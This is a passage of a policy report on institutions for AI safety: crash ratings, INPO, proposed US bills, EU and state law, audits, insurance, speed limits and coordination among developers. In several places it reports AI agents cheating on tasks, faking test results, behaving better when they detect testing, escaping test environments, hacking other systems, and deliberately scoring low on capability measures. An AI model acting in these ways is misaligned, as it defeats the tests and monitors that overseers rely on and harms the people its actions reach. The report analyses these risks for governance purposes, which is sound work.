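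Redesigning a car to improve its score could also make the car worse in other ways. In three of the eight redesigns that Mueller and colleagues studied, the risk of injury in the test rose because the carmaker hadn't adapted the seat belts and airbags to the new structure.

IIHS had no power to fine Mercedes-Benz or stop it from selling the C-Class. But shoppers could compare the ratings, and a carmaker that earned a good one could advertise it. In the race model, this lowers the safety cost, because a company that spends money on a stronger frame can recover some of it through sales. IIHS could also test any car on the market, so a carmaker couldn't avoid a bad rating by refusing to cooperate.

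Ratings can also prepare the way for regulation. IIHS stopped its roof-strength test in 2022 because the federal government had adopted similar standards.

### Grades for chief executives

The nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how INPO operated around 2010.

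INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other power companies, spent two weeks at the plant. INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public never saw the grades. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which a former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

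The executives had good reason to care about one another's plants, because every company could have lost public support after another Three Mile Island, however well it ran its own reactors. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which the oil-spill commission cites, Joseph Rees argues that the threat unsafe companies posed to the whole industry helped to unite it. Companies therefore offered to lend staff to weaker plants.

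The industry's mutual insurer and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), added to this pressure. The insurer could see INPO's grades and charged plants with better grades lower premiums. It also expected its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent supervision. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems. INPO came much closer to having the power to constrain companies than AISI has.

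Nuclear safety improved a great deal over INPO's first 30 years. Plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, for example. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC was also inspecting the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

### How Peach Bottom's managers resisted INPO

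INPO's grades didn't always work. A letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, lists more than two years of warnings about the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom nuclear plant before the NRC shut it down (enclosed in Austin 1988, a letter to the NRC on the company's behalf).

INPO's inspectors reported declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate met the company's leaders privately in April 1986, but by the end of that year the grade had improved only to a 4.

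On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses later told the company's investigators that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room, and that on one occasion everyone there had been asleep.

The company had started improvement programmes in 1985 and 1986, but Austin admitted that they had failed to correct the root causes. Pate thought the company's leaders had been defensive throughout and had blamed the plant's staff for problems that began at headquarters.

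The oil-spill commission treats Peach Bottom as the case that proved INPO's influence, and writes that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate, in a letter written much closer to the events, gives INPO less credit. According to Pate, the company running the plant had hired General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional, and after its managers failed to act, the engineers told the NRC what they had seen.

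INPO had more influence once the plant was closed, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it. INPO assembled a panel of industry experts, which condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. But before the shutdown, INPO's private grades and warnings had not been enough to change the company's behaviour, even though the insurer was already entitled to a copy of each evaluation.

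The oil-spill commission gives two examples of what can happen when a regulator leaves an industry to police itself. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies avoided regulation of coal ash, a toxic waste, by adopting a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

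### Answers, peers and regulators in AI

Four conditions made these bodies' findings effective: a duty to respond to them, buyers or insurers who cared about the results, companies that shared one another's losses, and a regulator that could act. Each of these conditions is partly present in the AI industry.

Developers have no general duty to answer AISI or CAISI in public. Anthropic voluntarily published its own investigation after AISI reported on Mythos 5. Under a rule like the NTSB's, Larch would have to state whether it would fix the ransomware flaw completely, partly or not at all, and explain any refusal. This would be a very small burden on Larch, and its customers and Alder would know what it planned to do. But the testers would have to publish their findings too, which CAISI is not allowed to do.

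AI companies share some losses. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos led the White House to consider vetting every company's new models, and a serious accident at one developer could bring stricter rules for all of them. But AI companies also gain customers when a rival does badly. In 1979 most American power companies had low enmity, in the race model's terms, because they had regional monopolies and could lend each other their best engineers without losing business.

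The six companies that signed the White House accord have already agreed to regular meetings and outside audits. The accord would work more like INPO if the same auditor graded all six and showed every grade to all six chief executives. The companies might resist. The oil-spill commission expected oil companies to worry about revealing secrets to competitors and breaking antitrust law, and AI companies have at least as much reason to worry about their secrets.

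The US government has shown that it can act against a dangerous model, but the link between the testers and that power is weaker than it was in the nuclear industry. A plant manager knew that INPO would report serious problems to the NRC and that the NRC could shut the plant. CAISI can pass its results to officials, but outsiders can't tell which results would lead those officials to delay a model.

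### The nearest thing to crash ratings

The most prominent ratings of AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. In July 2026 its *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Reviewers graded on the American school scale, from A+ to F. The table also shows the grades from the previous edition, in winter 2025.

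| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Previous grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

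Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved, three kept the same grade and four got worse. Car ratings, by contrast, improved after IIHS introduced its test. But the two editions were only half a year apart, and grades can also fall because reviewers become stricter. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This suggests that the companies were not competing for better grades.

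There are some signs of the behaviour that a rating is meant to encourage. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, and the institute's page *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* attributes this to OpenAI's wider range of tests and its work with various outside testers. However, OpenAI may have done this for reasons other than the rating.

When the previous edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in an article carried by Magzter that AI companies "just don't have the incentives to prioritize safety". The index can change those incentives only if customers, investors or recruits act on it. It isn't well suited to customers, because they choose models and it grades companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business readers, treated the grades as a reason to ask questions about suppliers, but warned that the grades don't certify how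 safely any particular model performs.

A rating of individual models would be closer to a crash rating. It could measure, for example, how often each model cheats on tasks. Suppose one of Larch's models cheated in 1% of test runs and another in 40%. If real work resembled the tests, a business could expect about ten cases of cheating per 1,000 tasks from the first model and 400 from the second. A single grade for Larch would hide this difference.

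Cheating by AI agents is a promising subject for such a rating because it hurts the customer directly. A company that pays for working software doesn't want an agent that fakes the test results. Crash ratings have the same advantage, since the person who buys the car usually rides in it. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people who never paid for the model, so customers have much less reason to pay for protection against this. An insurer would care about that danger only if it had to cover the victims' losses.

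### Where the comparison breaks down

Crash testers and carmakers largely agree on what counts as harm. A dummy's instruments measure the force on its neck and legs, and engineers know roughly what that force does to a person. Cheating by an AI model is harder to define. In its own tests, AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI uses an automated monitor that may miss some cases, so it treats its figures as minimum estimates. A tester with a different definition or a better monitor could get a different rate from the same model. Unlike a car, a model may also behave better than usual if it picks up signs that it is being tested.

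Car crashes are common enough to show whether a safety rating works. In 2014, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States. Nobody can yet check whether AI models with low cheating rates cause fewer catastrophes.

Reactors almost never melt down, so INPO relied on more frequent signs of trouble, such as failures of safety systems and workers' exposure to radiation. For AI, such signs could include escapes from test environments and unauthorised attacks, like the 19 that AISI found in its own tests. A body like the NTSB could investigate each one, but only if developers reported them all.

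But nuclear companies didn't create INPO until after Three Mile Island, and the NTSB makes most of its recommendations after somebody has been hurt. Responding to accidents is a poor way to deal with dangers that could kill a very large number of people the first time something goes wrong.

AI also changes much faster than cars or reactors. IIHS's poor rating of the 1996 Chevrolet Blazer applied to vehicles built over ten years. OpenAI's main releases in 2026 were about eight to eleven weeks apart, so a developer that took the NTSB's full 90 days to reply might already have replaced the model. But developers can sometimes fix flaws much faster than carmakers can. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so a deadline of days would be reasonable for some findings, though not for those that require retraining a model.

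## Laws that attach consequences to test results

A developer required to respond to a tester's findings could still choose not to act on them. A law can attach heavier consequences to a bad result, such as delaying the release, fining the developer or letting people the developer harms recover their losses. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress that would impose some of these consequences. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

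None of them is close to passing. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who wrote most of the proposals, take control of Congress that month, but President Trump could still veto what they pass. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

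### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, developers could not release an advanced model until it had been approved. Independent verification organisations, outside bodies that test models in place of government staff, would examine it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But under a licensing law, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas in June the commerce secretary had to act first, by deciding to take Mythos 5 off the market.

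An older bill shows why the penalty matters as much as the rule. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, proposed a federal testing programme for advanced AI. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, the Energy Department would have run the programme, and developers that deployed a model without complying would have paid at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, 60 days of illegal sales would cost a developer $60 million. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day, so the fine would be little more than one day's revenue. A law that restricts deployment in this way therefore needs fines that rise with revenue, or a court order that stops the sales.

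If its penalty works, a law that attaches consequences to test results sets a minimum level of safety for every developer it covers. In the race model, this minimum also lets the leading developer be safer.

The obvious drawback is delay. A 60-day review would take about as long as the gap between OpenAI's main releases in 2026. Every model would arrive 60 days later, but the review would not halve the pace of releases, because a company can build its next model while reviewers test the last one. The delay would be worse if models had to queue for review. If reviewers can finish ten models a year and developers submit 14, the backlog grows by four models and the wait by nearly five months each year.

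Reviewers will also block some safe models and clear some dangerous ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models submitted are dangerous, and that the tests catch 80% of those but wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would block 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about 70% of its refusals would be wrong. Of the 865 models it cleared, 10 would be dangerous, or 1.2%, compared with 5% of those submitted. The risk would be much lower, but the regulator would spend much of its time arguing with developers whose models were safe. If models recognise the tests and behave well in them, the tests will catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones.

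Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies drug regulation, and Carson Ezell share some of Lyons's doubts about the comparison with medicines. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they point out that an AI product is hard to define because a model changes when somebody retrains it or connects it to new tools. AI testers also don't yet have an equivalent of the drug trial, though a licensing law would give developers a strong reason to pay for one.

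An act of Congress would address Conner's complaint that the president restricts models without explicit authority, but it would not end the legal disputes. American courts limit how much government power Congress can give private bodies, so the Commerce Department would probably have to make the final decision, whatever the verification organisations recommended. A developer that wanted to publish its model's parameters might also argue that the government was restricting speech in advance.

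Other proposals would let the government shut down models or block their release. *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September Senate draft that combined a power to block releases with a duty of care for AI companies, and would have overridden state AI laws.

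The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with models that detect signs they are being tested. A law that requires approval before release keeps a model with inconclusive results off the market, while a law that only lets the government withdraw a model leaves it on sale until the government can show that it is dangerous.

How much the government must show before it can block a model depends on the law's wording. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill with a demanding standard, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model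 escaping its developer's control. Larch's ransomware flaw might not qualify, since many small attacks can do great damage even if no single attack poses an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage.

### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would start testing earlier, with government evaluators working inside AI companies and testing each model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would pay civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according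 to Targeted News Service, and were still asking experts for comments on the outline.

Testing models before internal use could catch dangers that a rule applying only at launch would miss, like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator working inside the company could also read monitoring logs and ask engineers what worries them, which is hard to do in a week with an early snapshot. Amodei writes that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, who have "employee-like access" under the plan he published in September.

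The government would need a legal right of entry, evaluators companies could trust with secrets, and an official ready to act on their reports. In the race model, embedded evaluators mostly make a minimum level of safety harder to evade. They might also lower the safety cost, because a company that learns of a flaw months before launch can fix it without delaying the release.

American bank supervisors have long worked inside the largest banks, and their experience suggests that evaluators placed inside AI companies could come to defer to them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and colleagues who were afraid to speak up. One interviewee reported seeing this deference set in within three weeks. Moving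 evaluators between companies every year or so would reduce the problem, but each newcomer would have to learn an unfamiliar system.

Staffing is another difficulty. Placing ten evaluators in each of six companies, at $400,000 per evaluator per year, would cost $24 million a year, more than twice CAISI's entire budget. A cheaper programme might send in people who couldn't understand what they were looking at.

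The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI could release seven to ten more major models in that time.

### A limit on how fast capabilities grow

The draft would also give CAISI powers that are new in American legislation. CAISI could require each company to set and keep to a limit on how fast its models improve, or on the resources it uses to develop them, such as computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. CAISI currently has to ask developers for models, and officials have told it not to publish its assessments. The draft would give it more power over developers than any safety institution has today.

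A legal limit on how far a developer could advance in a year would affect the benefit of winning the race more than the burden of safety work. Developers hurry partly because the first to automate its research might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. With a limit, a one-month lead would be worth less, so developers would have less reason to cut corners to get it.

Measuring growth is the difficult part. Suppose the law allowed a rise of 10 points on some capability scale every six months. A developer would not know that its new model scored 18 points higher until after training it, and would then have a reason to make the model score badly. Computing power is easier to count in advance. But if better methods halve the computing needed for a given result each year, a fixed limit would allow twice as much progress after one year and four times as much after two, so CAISI would have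 to keep lowering it.

A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. It would not restrict anyone, but a limit on growth would need this kind of data.

### Verification without a federal standard

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It began as a bipartisan compromise. Trahan supported the July version with the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version would have required the largest developers to publish model cards, manage catastrophic risks under a written framework, report incidents and accept independent audits. Smaller developers would have had lighter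 duties. The sponsors wanted uniform national rules instead of differing state ones.

The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from June, would probably have overridden more state law than Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which leaves stronger state laws in place. The law firm DLA Piper warns in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft's wording could displace three state laws on frontier developers. That draft would also have established CAISI in statute, so that a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it alone. Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

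The revised bill relies on independent verification organisations, like MONITOR, but sets no binding federal safety standards. A verifier would therefore have to judge each developer largely against that developer's own policy. If Larch's policy promised to test for ransomware requests split into parts and Alder's did not mention them, both companies could pass with the same flaw. Larch would even run a greater risk than Alder, because it had made a promise it could break.

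Under this approach, Congress would not have to choose a test that the next model might make useless, and verification could begin before the government had agreed on standards. Developers would also learn whether their rivals kept their promises. But the only serious consequence of a bad result would be that the government could block the model, and officials would have to decide whether to do so without an agreed line between safe and dangerous.

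### What the European Union can already do

The European Union doesn't have to wait for a new law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, working through its AI Office. The procedure has four steps:

1. The office asks a developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or to the source code.
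3. It can require the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million, about eleven days' revenue. Losing access to the European market would usually cost much more. The law therefore sets a minimum level of safety for anyone who wants European customers, and it reduces what a developer gains by breaking the rules to win the race. But the Commission has to open a case, and the developer can keep selling the model until the Commission acts.

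The first important cases may concern events that happened before any sale. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the law's research exemption covered such testing.

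The lawyers have a reasonable argument. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the law defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a simulation by accident doesn't obviously fit that definition.

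The Commission can answer that developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale. It would be odd if a company that puts a model on the European market could leave the model's behaviour in testing out of that assessment. This answer is stronger for a model that later went on sale than for one that never did. If the exemption covers both kinds of model, Europe's powers would begin only after one of the most dangerous stages is over, and the Commission would have no equivalent of the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use.

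### What California and New York compel

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

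New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar disclosures, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators and the governor agreed to remove that ban. So neither state can stop a launch because of a bad test result.

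SB 53 still turns a company's own promise into a legal duty, which no voluntary institution can do. A company that publishes a framework and then skips the tests in it has broken the law. But the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to narrow its theft standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 would probably have been lawful under SB 53. A company that worries about penalties may also promise less in the first place.

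The fines are also small, since a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than half an hour. The laws matter more for the information they produce, because prompt incident reports give customers, insurers and federal officials something to act on. In the race model, the laws change little directly, except that each company can see sooner whether its rivals are keeping their commitments.

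### Who pays the auditor

Published reports are only as reliable as the checks on them. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Audits may therefore become common before any law requires them. The auditors' findings will depend on how much they can see and who employs them.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. Higher levels give auditors more time and access and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, verification is continuous and meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second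 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The upper levels need methods that researchers have not yet developed.

The levels would make the word "audited" more informative. Without them, Alder and Larch could both advertise an independent audit, even if one auditor spent three weeks with Alder's chatbot and another spent a year inside Larch.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want the field to explore payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Anthropic's draft bill would allow a developer to pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The draft would protect better by requiring evaluators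 who find an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much payment affects audits. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements.

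When factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors, the auditors reported many of them as just below the legal pollution limit when their true pollution was higher. Auditors the factories did not choose were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. This is good evidence for not letting AI developers choose their own auditors. But pollution is much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive, and the Gujarat regulator could punish a factory that failed. Mandatory audits of AI developers would need a regulator with similar power, unless customers or insurers refused to deal with developers that did badly.

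### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under ordinary negligence law, a person harmed by an AI system usually has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult if the developer holds the evidence. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as an agent hacking a company unrelated to its task. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a separate House draft that would make it easier to sue developers for damages. Courts may also be able to order remedies other than money. Lau and colleagues describe Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

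Liability makes the developer pay for risks that it now passes on to other people. Suppose Larch's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $30 million a year would reduce the chance to 0.4%. Larch can pay victims $2 billion before it goes bankrupt. An insurer would charge the expected damage plus 20%.

| What is being counted | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Yearly saving |
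|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage to everyone | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Expected cost to Larch, liable but uninsured | $20 million | $8 million | $12 million |
| Larch's premium for full insurance | $120 million | $48 million | $72 million |

The safeguard benefits society overall, since it costs $30 million and prevents $60 million of expected damage. Without insurance, Larch won't buy it, because bankruptcy limits what Larch can lose, so the safeguard saves it only $12 million. If the law makes Larch insure the full $10 billion, the safeguard saves it $72 million in premiums, which is more than it costs. In the race model, compulsory insurance lowers the safety cost, to below zero in this example.

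The insurer must be able to tell whether Larch has the safeguard and whether it works. Otherwise it will charge the same premium either way, and the premium will give Larch no incentive to adopt the safeguard. If insurers relied on testers for this, the testers would directly affect developers' costs without having any legal power, much as INPO's grades affected what nuclear plants paid for insurance. Insurers would also have a reason to pay for better tests, because a model that hid its behaviour in tests would cost them money.

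Insurance fails for the largest disasters. No insurer could pay for a pandemic, and if cover were limited to $2 billion, the safeguard in the example would save Larch only about $14 million, less than it costs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident shows that a developer was running an uninsurable risk, courts could add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. The developer would then pay while it still had the money and the victims were still alive. But juries would have to estimate the probability of an event that had never happened, and a developer that happened to have no small accidents would pay nothing.

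American nuclear law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, every reactor owner has to contribute. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial reason to care about their rivals' safety. Compulsory insurance of this kind would add to the SAFE AI Act's liability rule. Congress would also need to decide who pays when a criminal uses a model that somebody else has modified.

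### Amodei's speed limit

In November, Amodei asked Congress for several of these measures together. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) had already said in June that transparency laws and similar steps "are not enough". The November plan has five parts: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to slow or block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he thinks is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

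Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Testers could use the wait to look for sabotage or hidden aims before the model could pass them on to its successor.

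Such a wait matters more as AI research gets faster. Suppose each generation of models takes half as long to build as the one before, starting with 120 days, then 60, 30 and 15. The first four generations take 225 days, and the next four take about two weeks. With a 60-day wait before each of those later four, they would take about 254 days. With a 14-day wait, they would take 70. This assumes that developers make no progress during the wait. In practice, their staff could keep working with older models, so the delay would be shorter.

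The effect of a compulsory wait depends on how the law defines "much stronger". If the law compares a model with the same company's previous one, a developer could take several small steps and never trigger the wait. If it compares the model with the best one in the industry, only the leader has to wait, and its lead shrinks. In the race model, a smaller lead could make both developers less careful. A fixed wait also gives companies a reason to finish training sooner so that the wait starts earlier. This is one way a compulsory wait could backfire as Qi's model predicts. A government could avoid this by letting a developer end the wait early if its model passed demanding tests, or by extending the wait if the model failed them.

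### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had argued against long government reviews in the spring, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase means that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Established companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than new ones, and a rule that delays every company helps the leader keep its lead.

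Amodei expected the accusation, and mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had faced it before for supporting regulation. Anthropic can also point to what it has given up, including at least six weeks of training time that no law required it to forgo. That shows some sincerity, but Amodei could be sincere and still favour rules that suit the company.

A better reply is that the proposed laws would spare small companies. Congressman Obernolte's office said the July version of FRONTIER applied only to developers that spend substantial amounts on AI research, so that smaller ones could avoid needless paperwork. California's law likewise places its main duties on companies above a revenue threshold. These rules would apply to a start-up only once it was no longer small, although the prospect of them might discourage investors from funding that growth.

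The details of Anthropic's own draft bill also support the critics. It would let developers pay their evaluators, make it hard for the government to block a model, and override some state laws. A self-interested company would want much the same. But Congress has not simply copied the draft. None of the three main proposals overrides stronger state laws, and the SAFE AI Act would send in government evaluators.

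Some critics share Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry police itself. On this view, the remedy for regulatory capture is a regulator independent of the companies. Sacks's argument is strongest against particular clauses, such as a wait that only preserves the leader's position, and much weaker as a case for having no rules, because having none also benefits the leader.

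### The designs compared

| Design | Power it needs | What it changes in the race | Legal state in December 2026 | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate (MONITOR Act) | Refusing approval | Minimum level of safety | Introduced 3 December | Queues, false alarms, weak fines |
| Evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI Act) | Right of entry and power to block | Minimum level of safety, safety cost | Discussion draft | Evaluators defer to their hosts |
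| Limit on capability growth (SAFE AI Act) | Binding limits on development | Prize for winning | Discussion draft | Growth is hard to measure and easy to hide |
| Outside verification (FRONTIER Act) | Compulsory checks and power to block | Knowledge of whether rivals keep promises | Revised bill | Companies promise little |
| EU AI Act | Fines and removal from the market | Minimum level of safety, prize for winning | In force | Acts late, and may not cover research |
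| State disclosure laws | Fines | Knowledge of whether rivals keep promises | California's in force, New York's from January | Small fines, no power to stop a launch |
| Mandatory audits | Access and an authority that acts on results | Minimum level of safety | White House deadline of 31 December, no federal law | Companies choose lenient auditors |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Courts and an insurance requirement | Safety cost | Liability in draft bills | Disasters too large to insure |
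| Wait of 60 to 90 days (Amodei's plan) | Control over internal use | Size of the lead, prize for winning | Proposal, with a voluntary 14 days at Anthropic | Small steps avoid it, or only the leader waits |

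## Agreements to slow several developers at once

A wait that applies only to the leading developer shrinks its lead. Suppose Larch is three months ahead of Alder, and a rule makes Larch alone wait two months before it uses a new model. Larch's lead falls to one month, and in the race model the level of safety it can maintain while staying ahead falls by two-thirds. If Alder also has to wait two months when it reaches the same point, Larch keeps its three-month lead and both companies get more time for safety work. Similarly, a limit on American developers alone would shrink their lead over Chinese developers.

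An agreement that slows several developers together needs four things:

1. A shared limit that every party understands in the same way, such as a maximum amount of computing power for one training run.
2. A way to check that the parties are keeping to it.
3. A cost for breaking it that outweighs the gain.
4. An answer to outsiders, the developers who never signed.

### Promising to slow down if others do

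A company that won't slow down alone may still promise to slow down if enough others do. Suppose Larch, Alder and a third company, Rowan, each choose whether to slow down for six months. The invented payoffs below combine a company's profits with what it gains from a lower risk of disaster.

| Companies that slow down | Payoff to each that slows | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 | – |
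| Two | 4 | 8 |
| One | 1 | 5 |
| None | – | 3 |

Each of the three companies does better by racing, whatever the other two do. A company gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down if both others slow down, 5 and 4 if only one does, and 3 and 1 if neither does. So all three race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if they all slowed down.

Now suppose the companies can sign a conditional promise, which takes effect only when enough of them have signed.

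| Signatures needed | Others who sign | Payoff for signing | Payoff for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Two | 6 | 3 |
| Three | One or none | 3 | 3 |
| Two | Two | 6 | 8 |
| Two | One | 4 | 3 |
| Two | None | 3 | 3 |

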